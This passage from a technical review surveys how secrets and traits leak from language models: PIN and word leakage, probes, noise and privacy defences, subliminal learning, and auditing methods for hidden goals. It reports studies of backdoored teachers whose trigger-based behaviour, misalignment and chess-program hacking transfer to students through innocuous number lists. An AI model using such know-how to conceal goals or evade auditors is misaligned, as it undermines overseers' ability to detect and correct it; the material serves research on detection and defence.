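The observer needs to know which instruction the model received, because reversing the answers for Opus's ordinary stories would turn 78% into 22%. Holtzman and West instead told the reader to look for "conspicuous absences". This raised Opus's score from 25% to 60%, but Llama, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek stayed below 50%.

Active hiding does protect the secret from an observer who has no list of candidate words. With up to 20 guesses, readers named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. A story about spiral staircases and great lenses suggests one word, but a story about a furious man rules out only a few of the thousands of possible secret words.

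The absence of a word can identify it exactly, as Sonnet's stories show. When told to hide its secret actively, Sonnet wrote about a lighthouse in 10 or 11 of 15 stories, whatever the secret was, unless it was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader of the other stories could work out the secret from the missing lighthouse, much as a missing 47 points to the number 47.

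### Do stricter instructions help or hurt?

Bhardwaj and colleagues got the opposite result from Fairoze and colleagues. When they repeated their five-way PIN test on Qwen3-8B with the ordinary secrecy instruction, they identified the right condition for 79.2% of the lists. This fell to 60.0% when they told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, to 50.4% when they told it to act as if there were no password, and to 44.0% when they warned it that someone would audit the output for leakage. Even 44.0% is more than twice the 20% expected by chance.

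One possible explanation is that the models differ. In Fairoze and colleagues' own results, emphasis mattered a lot for Opus but not at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3-8B is probably much smaller than either.

The instructions also differ in content. The formal policy that made Opus leak more lists forbidden ways of expressing the value, which gives the model more reasons to avoid it. Two of the three stricter instructions for Qwen3-8B describe the result an auditor wants, a list of numbers unaffected by the password. The audit warning fits this explanation less well because it is more like a threat than a description, yet it worked best.

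A third possibility is that secrecy instructions counteract semantic leakage, the pull toward a word that occurs even when nobody has asked the model to hide it. When Holtzman and West gave models a word with no secrecy instruction, readers matched it to the right story 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The ordinary instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three and took GPT-5.4 below 50%, to 42%. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. On this view, text is neutral only if the attraction and the avoidance cancel. A stricter instruction would reduce leakage in a model whose text leans toward the secret and increase it in one whose text already leans away. Qwen3-8B may be in the first situation and Opus, when it writes numbers, in the second. Trying both sets of instructions on the same models would test this.

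Instructions may not work at all for some kinds of leakage. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* found that prompting could not stop the emotional tone of irrelevant text from affecting a model's output.

### The secret inside the model

A model can't avoid a number without using information about what the number is, and Holtzman and West suggest that this is why hiding a secret leaves a trace. To avoid the word "violin", for example, the model has to attend to it, which can tip a close decision between a story about an office and one about an orchestra.

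Researchers can check whether a model's internal activations contain the information by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's activations at the moment it produced the first token of its list, then trained probes on 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. The best probe identified the PIN's first digit 97.8% of the time, and the best probes for the four digit positions averaged about 80%. A probe trained with shuffled labels got 13.5%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

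In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found the same for forbidden topics in three open models. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it anyway. Probes could detect a forbidden concept much more easily than one absent from the prompt, though less easily than one the model had to include. The models' output also moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

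*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) traced the effect to particular parts of the network. Early layers suppressed the forbidden token, but a few middle-layer attention heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, amplified it. The rebound grew when long or related text followed the instruction, as usually happens with a system prompt.

A probe shows that information about the secret is present, but the model might not use it when choosing tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by changing the activations directly. They subtracted the average activation with no password from the average with a given PIN to get a direction associated with that PIN. Adding this direction when there was no password raised detection by as much as 80 percentage points, and removing it when there was one lowered detection by as much as 50. Those are the most extreme results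 from many combinations of PIN, layer and strength, and the average effect was about zero. Some internal directions can evidently affect the leak, but this method is not a dependable way to close it.

### What would remove the leak completely

Text leaks nothing about a secret if its distribution is the same whatever the secret is. For every text $t$, every context $c$ and every pair of possible secrets $s$ and $s'$,

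$$P(t \mid s, c) = P(t \mid s', c)$$

If a model is equally likely to write any given text whichever secret it holds, the likelihood ratio between any two secrets is always 1, so no amount of text changes the observer's odds. If the probability under two secrets differs for even one text the model might write, an observer who collects enough replies can tell those secrets apart.

In computer security, this condition is called noninterference. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines it as the condition that changes in a protected input cannot affect an observable output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that this is too strict for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one. They instead estimate the flow of information in bits by making small changes to the internal representation of part of a prompt and measuring how much the next-token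 distribution changes. An engineer can then set a limit above zero on that flow.

A model that leaks nothing can't follow the instruction "never output this number" literally. In a list of random two-digit numbers, it has to write its secret as often as any other number, about once in a hundred. Avoiding the secret leaves a gap in the numbers the model writes, and a filter that deletes every reply containing the secret leaves the same kind of gap. For a four-digit PIN in a list of ten numbers, the gap is tiny, because the filter would delete only about one list in a thousand.

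For a PIN, a researcher can check the condition by putting each of the 10,000 possible values in the prompt and comparing the results. There is no such list for a secret like "the company is low on capital". The alternative could be that the company has plenty of money, that it is about to be sold, or that the prompt doesn't mention its finances. Text that is independent of the secret under one of these comparisons may not be under another. Fairoze and colleagues similarly point out that, in training, nobody knows the full set of strings across which the model's output should stay the same.

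Other parts of the context may also depend on the secret. If the company has delayed orders because it is short of cash, an accurate report on the delays carries information about its finances. Sometimes the model has to use the secret, as when an authorised user asks it to plan the budget. The output must then depend on the secret only in permitted ways, which someone has to specify for every task.

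### Decoys and noise

The next simplest remedy after a change of wording is a decoy. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second, unrelated word to help them avoid thinking about the secret. For Llama 4, readers' accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while their accuracy on the decoy was 71%. For DeepSeek and Opus, accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points but stayed well above chance. Sonnet's leakage did not shift to the decoy.

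In 75 trials, readers named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as evidence that a model writes toward one idea at a time. The evidence is weak, because even if the two events were unrelated, they would coincide only once or twice in 75 trials. A decoy requires one sentence in the prompt, but it adds an unrequested theme to the text. The effect of a decoy on longer or more realistic secrets is unknown.

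Adding noise to the model's logits blurs the small differences that an observer relies on. Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise to the logits of 22 tokens that Qwen3-8B uses to write numbers. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one when the noise had a standard deviation of 2, and none when it was 4. They don't treat the drop as proof that noise works, because they ran the model at a lower numerical precision in the noisy tests than in the test without noise.

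Adding noise makes the model worse at predicting text, which raises its perplexity. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 8.30 to 8.80 with the weaker targeted noise and to 10.27 with the stronger. Adding noise to the whole vocabulary raised it to 19.3 and 252, respectively. The targeted noise had a small effect partly because most tokens in an encyclopedia are not numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 routinely changes the odds between two digits by a factor of seven or more, which would spoil an invoice or a calculation. Noise also weakens the evidence in each list without removing it, so an observer may be able to compensate by collecting more lists.

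### Training a model to ignore the secret

Training could directly teach the model to give the same distribution of replies whatever secret its prompt contains. For secrets drawn from a small set of values, such as PINs, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to write its secret at the same rate as any other value. That would remove the gap between the secret and other values, but training would also have to remove the distortion in the probabilities of other numbers.

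The nearest existing method is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue in its prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used it to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to leading questions and to text meant to defeat its safety training. Matching the model's outputs helped, and so did matching its internal activations.

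In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four versions of consistency training to teach two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They then tested how far this training carried over to new situations. All the training hints came before the question, and every version worked for hints in that position. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its influence. The models also ended up ignoring correct hints about as much as wrong ones. In the remaining errors, the hints mostly acted through the same attention heads as before training.

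These results are only suggestive because they concern hints rather than secrets. If training against leakage worked the same way, a model trained to ignore a PIN in its system prompt might still leak one from an email it read later. It might also lose some of its ability to use the PIN when it should. Partial success would still help, since the observer would need a hundred times as much text if training cut the KL divergence per token to a hundredth.

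### Limiting the secret's influence as the model writes

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, control the probabilities during generation, with no retraining. Their program first marks the sensitive words in a document. At each step it runs the model with and without those words and blends the two next-token distributions:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{private}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{public}}$$

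The method chooses the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the blend within a set distance of the public distribution. When $\lambda$ is zero, the output is independent of the marked words, given the rest of the document.

One test of the blending method used paraphrases of court cases. The attacker knew the model's weights and the rest of the document, and had to pick the hidden name, date or case number from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the model was only instructed to protect privacy, the attacker succeeded 63% of the time. Deleting the sensitive words before paraphrasing lowered this to 28%, and the blending method gave 26% at its strictest setting and 29% at its loosest. A judge model chose the blended paraphrases over those made from redacted documents 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Deletion alone therefore provided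 most of the benefit in this test.

The method has a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that adding or removing the marked words changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance for failure. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was between 16 and 66. Since $e^{16}$ is about nine million, the guarantee by itself rules out very little, and the evidence for privacy comes mainly from the failed attacks. The method also needs an extra run of the model at every step for each group of sensitive words, and it protects only the words the program has marked.

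### Keeping the secret out of the context

A secret that never enters the context can affect the text only through other things in the context that depend on it. Keeping the secret out is the most dependable remedy for passwords and keys, because an assistant usually needs to use them but doesn't need to know what they are. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent names the service it wants, and a separate vault program adds the credential and makes the call. The paper reports that this worked with a commercial vault, which its authors tested on their own account.

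Replacing secrets with blanks can stop an agent from working. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) instead replaces each credential with a random stand-in of the same format, and a program on the user's own computer restores the real one when a command needs it. Apart from its format, the stand-in is independent of the real credential, so an observer who recovered it from the model's output would learn nothing useful. None of 852 credentials planted in test sessions reached the model, compared with 23.5% when the software used labelled placeholders. Agents completed between 89.5% and 100% of 200 test tasks, depending on the model. With generic blanks they completed 2.5%, because a command containing a blank often no longer made sense. The software can still miss a secret it doesn't recognise, and the tests used artificial sessions.

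Stand-ins work for credentials because the model needs only their format. But an assistant that drafts a performance review or answers questions about medicines needs the actual contents of the user's records. Here, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating the contexts, so that the model instance that writes to outsiders has no access to the sensitive records. Another instance can read them and pass on only what the task requires. The final text can't carry more information about the records than the message between the two instances. If that message is a single yes or no, the limit is one bit.

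## Do a model's preferences and goals leak into unrelated text?

A preference or goal that a model acquired in training is in its weights, so keeping it out of the context doesn't hide it. The main evidence that such traits leak into unrelated text comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on text that the teacher generated and that never mentions the trait. If students of a teacher that prefers owls come to prefer owls, and students of an ordinary teacher don't, the first teacher's text must depend on its preference.

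### From a teacher's numbers to a student's preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They turned a copy of an ordinary chat model into a teacher, usually with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on the remaining lists to produce the student, which never saw the system prompt. Finally, they asked the student 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal.

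The two controls were the original model and a student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt. The second control mattered because training on thousands of number lists might change what a model says about animals, no matter how the lists were produced.

Students of the owl teacher named owls more often than the controls did, by 48 percentage points according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also found the effect for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems.

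They also used a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code, a kind of training that makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The misaligned teacher's student again gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, unlike the control students.

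A filter might have missed hints that a careful reader could find, so the researchers read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from them. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

Most other models could not learn the preference from the numbers either. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore limits the effect to teachers and students with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". If the numbers had contained a meaningful hint, like the spiral staircase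 that gave away "lighthouse", the Qwen2.5 students should have picked up the preference too. The number lists are more like the lists that leaked a PIN, which were hard to decode using other models' weights.

### A theorem about one training step

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the training text is about. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the error.

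The reason is easiest to see when the student imitates the teacher's full next-token distributions. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change to the starting weights that gave the teacher its trait. The student's first step $\Delta_S$ then follows the rule that applied to recovering a steering vector, $\Delta_S \approx \eta F\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the Fisher matrix $F$ now covers all the weights. The overlap between the two changes is

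$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\Delta_T^{\top}F\,\Delta_T \approx 2\eta D$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's distributions and the original model's on the training text. KL divergence is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. It points at least partly toward the teacher whenever the trait has shifted the probabilities of the training text, even if that text is only numbers.

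This guarantee is weak because "toward" means only that the angle between the two changes is less than 90 degrees. With billions of weights, it could be 89.9 degrees. Actual fine-tuning also takes many steps and usually uses sampled tokens. The derivation applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas a teacher given a system prompt to love owls has the same weights as the student. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta_T$ no longer describes the difference between the two models and the argument fails, which fits the result with Qwen.

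Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than number lists, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. The control students trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no system prompt.

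Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control students did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The owl result could be due to chance.

The researchers then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students' preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A second judge model flagged only seven dolphin paraphrases that had softened or reversed the insult, about 0.3% of those it examined.

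The insults were a weaker test than they seem. Control students trained on faithful paraphrases of the same insults showed no less preference for dolphins than the original model did, so the insults' content apparently did not reduce that preference. Also, no human readers checked the paraphrases, and a model that prefers dolphins might choose slightly slanted words that both judges missed. Still, the results make it hard to attribute the effect to the meaning of the sentences.

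### How a list of numbers can carry a love of cats

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed coupled tokens as the explanation. A model's internal state has far fewer numbers than its vocabulary has tokens, so the weights that produce the logits of unrelated tokens inevitably overlap. Raising the logit of "owl" might therefore raise the logit of "087" a little. The owl teacher would then write "087" more often, and training a student to write "087" would make it more likely to say "owl". *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Zur and colleagues found number tokens that raise the logits of particular animals, and animals that raise the logits of particular numbers.

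Coupling seems to explain at most a small part of how students acquire the preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that when Schrodi and colleagues removed the coupled tokens from the training data, the students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues add that a student that had simply become more likely to say "cat" should also say it when asked for its least favourite animal, but their students never do.

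Schrodi and colleagues found that the evidence of a teacher's preference is at a few positions in the lists, which they call divergence tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would continue most lists the same way, but occasionally they would choose different numbers. When the researchers excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared. This is consistent with how likelihood ratios work, since a token that every candidate teacher would write doesn't help distinguish them. The finding doesn't explain why learning to write 412 instead of 418 in a few places makes a student prefer owls.

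Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. They record the activations $h$ of the original model just before it starts its reply to a number prompt $x$, once with the system prompt about cats and once with a neutral one. The teacher's vector is the average difference:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

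The student's vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's when both are given the neutral prompt. As training progressed, the direction of the student's vector became more similar to that of the teacher's. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity between the two vectors stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

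They tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the effect:

- **Teacher's vector, sufficiency.** They removed the system prompt and added the vector to the original model while it wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired the preference.
- **Teacher's vector, necessity.** They kept the system prompt but deleted the vector from the teacher's activations. Its numbers lost nearly all of their effect on students.
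- **Student's vector, sufficiency.** They added the vector to the original model, which then expressed the preference without any fine-tuning.
- **Student's vector, necessity.** They reset the student's activations along this direction to the original model's values. This removed over half of the preference, though not all of it.

Adding a vector that means "cats" can affect numbers because it changes the activations on which every logit depends. Some of the effects are expected, such as a higher logit for "cat". Others are side effects of how the particular network packs many concepts into a limited space, and these slightly raise the logits of some numbers and lower others. Filtering deletes text that shows the expected effects but keeps text that shows the side effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce all the side effects at once by learning the vector, which also makes it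 love cats. In a different network, the direction for cats has different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo-3-7B's own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with the same trait.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, those whose vectors most changed the original model's stated preference were mostly the ones that students came to prefer (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, had no effect on preferences, and students didn't come to prefer any of those animals. Even random vectors, which have no meaning, passed from teacher to student.

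Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the explanations on the same data. They measured how training a student on the outputs of each of 30 teachers changed its probability of giving each of 30 answers, such as colours. Across twelve versions of this experiment, the correlations with these changes were between −0.13 and 0.44 for two measures of token coupling, and between 0.35 and 0.81 for a measure based on adding the teacher's prompt vector to the student.

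Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of the steering-vector account. In their experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, when the teacher had an added steering vector, the student learned that vector at the same layer. But when the teacher had a system prompt instead, the student showed no such match at any layer, although it acquired the preference at least as well. The conflict may come partly from what each group compared the student with. Hadley and Gultepe built their cat vector from requests to "tell me about" cats and other animals, while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt itself caused. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

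Both groups agree that the numbers carry the trait through accidental features of the network. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if the trait were carried by sensible associations, such as cats' nine lives leading to more nines.

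A single vector also seems too simple for some of what students can learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. It then continued word lists and answered general requests, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from the text. On new inputs, the predictions of a student trained on this text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector trained directly on the task reached 39%. When the researchers added one half to every input, the vector's score fell to 11%, while the student's fell only to 29%. They applied the vector at one layer and one token position, so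 a more flexible vector might do better.

### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a restricted change to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. Cloud and colleagues used a rank of 8 for their open models.

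In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the restriction causes the effect. As they raised the rank, transfer grew to a peak, at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and then shrank. It vanished under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and none with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

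*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

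More data closed the gap, and with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning and every rank tested transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent transferred the preference with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, even though both runs had the same number of training steps. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened transfer in high-rank students.

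Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favour simple changes to the model. A student with many trainable weights and few lists can memorise each list, but a student with few trainable weights or many lists does better to learn a single change that accounts for all the lists. That change is simple when the trait is a preference. Feng and colleagues expect more complex traits to need higher ranks, but have only preliminary evidence for this.

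Nief and colleagues also found that the preference a student shows can depend on the system prompt. They fine-tuned a rank-8 student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". The student named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, 1% with Qwen's default prompt, and 13% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 9%. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results don't show whether more data would remove this dependence. A tester who changes the system prompt could wrongly conclude that a student had learned nothing.

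### What the data contain and what a student learns

These disputes are about when a student learns the trait. Whether the text contains the trait is a separate question, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, answer it for teachers with a system prompt. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's system prompt and $s$ any other. The average negative log-probability that the original model gives the teacher's replies when its own prompt is $s$ equals

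$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no other prompt can explain the replies better, and under mild conditions on the weights, every other prompt explains them worse. With unlimited replies, the numbers are therefore enough to identify the system prompt exactly. The proof assumes ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 and no filtering, but real datasets are finite and filtered.

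A student model can fail to learn a trait that its training data contain. Hu and colleagues trained two Llama-3 models on lists of numbers from copies of themselves that preferred a particular animal, and the students' preferences barely changed. Yet a search for the system prompt that best explained the same lists found prompts naming the right animal. The preference did appear in the students when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing. It also appeared when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into the model's internal vectors. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and different training settings, and got one of the same models to name the teacher's animal almost every time.

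A student that shows no trait is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is clean. If a student shows a trait that the controls don't, that is good evidence that the text depended on something about the teacher, but the student's trait may not exactly match the teacher's. In one of Zhao and Zhong's experiments, data from a teacher with a preference for emerald raised the probability of "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's preferred answer.

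### Choosing text instead of writing it

Text can also carry a trait when no model with that trait wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ comes with a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. They choose a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait and use a model to score every pair:

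$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p, s)}{P(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}$$

Logit-linear selection scores each pair of replies by how much a system prompt raises the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred reply's log-probability is 2.0 nats higher without the prompt and 2.3 nats higher with it, the pair scores 0.3. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student to favour the preferred replies in them, without the system prompt. A student trained on a selection that contained no Spanish replied in Spanish. Students trained on other selections expressed a love of an animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

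This effect readily passes between different models, unlike the effect of number lists. Hu and colleagues used the small OLMo-2-1B to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000, once for flattery and once for a wish to harm people. Training on the selected pairs increased the chosen trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on random pairs. There are about $2^{158{,}000}$ ways to choose 25,000 pairs from 740,000, so the selection could in principle carry up to about 158,000 bits, which is ample to convey a trait.

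Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the method's inventors, explain it with the low-rank structure that Golowich, Liu and Shetty found in tables of logits. They approximate the log-probability of a reply as a product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and reply:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p, r)$$

The trait is then a direction, $\phi(s) - \phi(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is an empty system prompt. A pair about tax returns might, by coincidence, point slightly in the direction of loving owls. Thousands of pairs selected for that coincidence add up to a strong push, and the student behaves as if it had the system prompt $s$.

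The notes explain transfer between models by assuming that $\psi$ is roughly the same in all of them. If that held for every kind of text, a teacher's number lists should also affect other models, but they mostly don't. This is likely because the meaning of ordinary prose is largely the same across models, while the accidental associations of three-digit numbers are not. This explanation fits a related method called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference answers ordinary requests and filtered versions of its answers can affect other models. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found that people and judge models could often identify the preference by reading the answers.

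Developers now use language models to filter training data and to choose between replies, so a model could pass on a trait through the text it selects, even if it writes none of that text.

### From preferences to goals

Most of this evidence concerns a favourite animal, colour or tree, usually set by a system prompt. The original claim is about goals that a model acquired in training, pursues only in some situations and may conceal. Dubiński and colleagues want to know whether traits such as a secret loyalty to a person or government can transfer, but they tested simpler proxies because such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably.

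One stand-in was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise, then trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with the women's names used in the teacher's training, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. Neither answered in French when prompts had men's names or no names. For women's names not used in the teacher's training, the students answered in French 20.2% of the time.

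The other was cheating at chess. The researchers added a steering vector to Qwen3.6-27B that made it hack a chess program, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students.

The backdoor result is evidence that a hidden goal could affect token probabilities on ordinary prompts. The teacher's number lists contained no names or French, yet a student could learn both the behaviour and its trigger from them. The size of the effect depended on favourable conditions. The researchers trained the students on up to 32 of the teacher's token probabilities at each position, and kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher compared with the original model. When they trained on sampled tokens instead, they needed 4.5 million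 lists rather than 90,000, and the share of French answers peaked at 17.0%. On the random-network task, a student trained on sampled tokens learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values.

A tendency to hack one chess program is also simpler than a goal that a model pursues by different means in different settings. The misaligned teacher in Cloud and colleagues' experiment also comes close to having a concealed goal, since its training changed its behaviour on many subjects, but it did not hide the change. No teacher in these experiments acquired a concealed goal through reinforcement learning. The researchers also knew which trait to test the student for. If a student inherited a goal along with the habit of hiding it, questions like those about favourite animals might not reveal either.

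## Can an auditor read a hidden goal from token probabilities?

The researchers who asked student models about owls already knew that the teacher model preferred owls. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal usually doesn't know what to ask about, and needs a method that suggests what the goal might be. Researchers published several such methods in 2026. The methods differ mainly in what the auditor must have, such as two versions of the model or only text that the model wrote.

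### With the model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than its original training did, so comparing the two versions removes most of what an auditor isn't interested in. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of the two versions on ordinary web text. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

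where $\ell_{\text{B}}$ is the logit in the original model and $\ell_{\text{FT}}$ the logit in the fine-tuned one. With the recommended settings, the method works as follows:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, compute the change for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each context, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

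The web texts don't have to be related to the fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes tends to give "cake" a slightly higher logit in many contexts.

An auditor could use log-probabilities instead of logits, because the two differ by the same amount for every token in a context and so give the same ranking. But the auditor needs them for the whole vocabulary. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in the middle of a news story from one in ten million to one in a million. That adds 2.3 to its logit relative to other tokens, which could easily put it on the list. The word would still almost never appear in sampled text, and it would rank far below the 5 to 20 most likely tokens for which some commercial services return log-probabilities.

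Counting tokens one at a time doesn't show which ones rise together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They put the changes in a table $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, and set everything except the largest increases to zero. They then approximated the table as a product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries:

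$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts, and $W$ records how strongly each group rises in each context. One test used a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The method finds whatever training changed, including changes caused by incidental features of the data such as these headings.

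An earlier method compares the two models' activations instead of their logits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, average the difference in activations over 10,000 random texts at each of the first five token positions. They translate the average into tokens, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever the model has learned. They tested this on 33 models with implanted facts, preferences or bad habits. Compared with an agent that could only chat with the models, a GPT-5 agent with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

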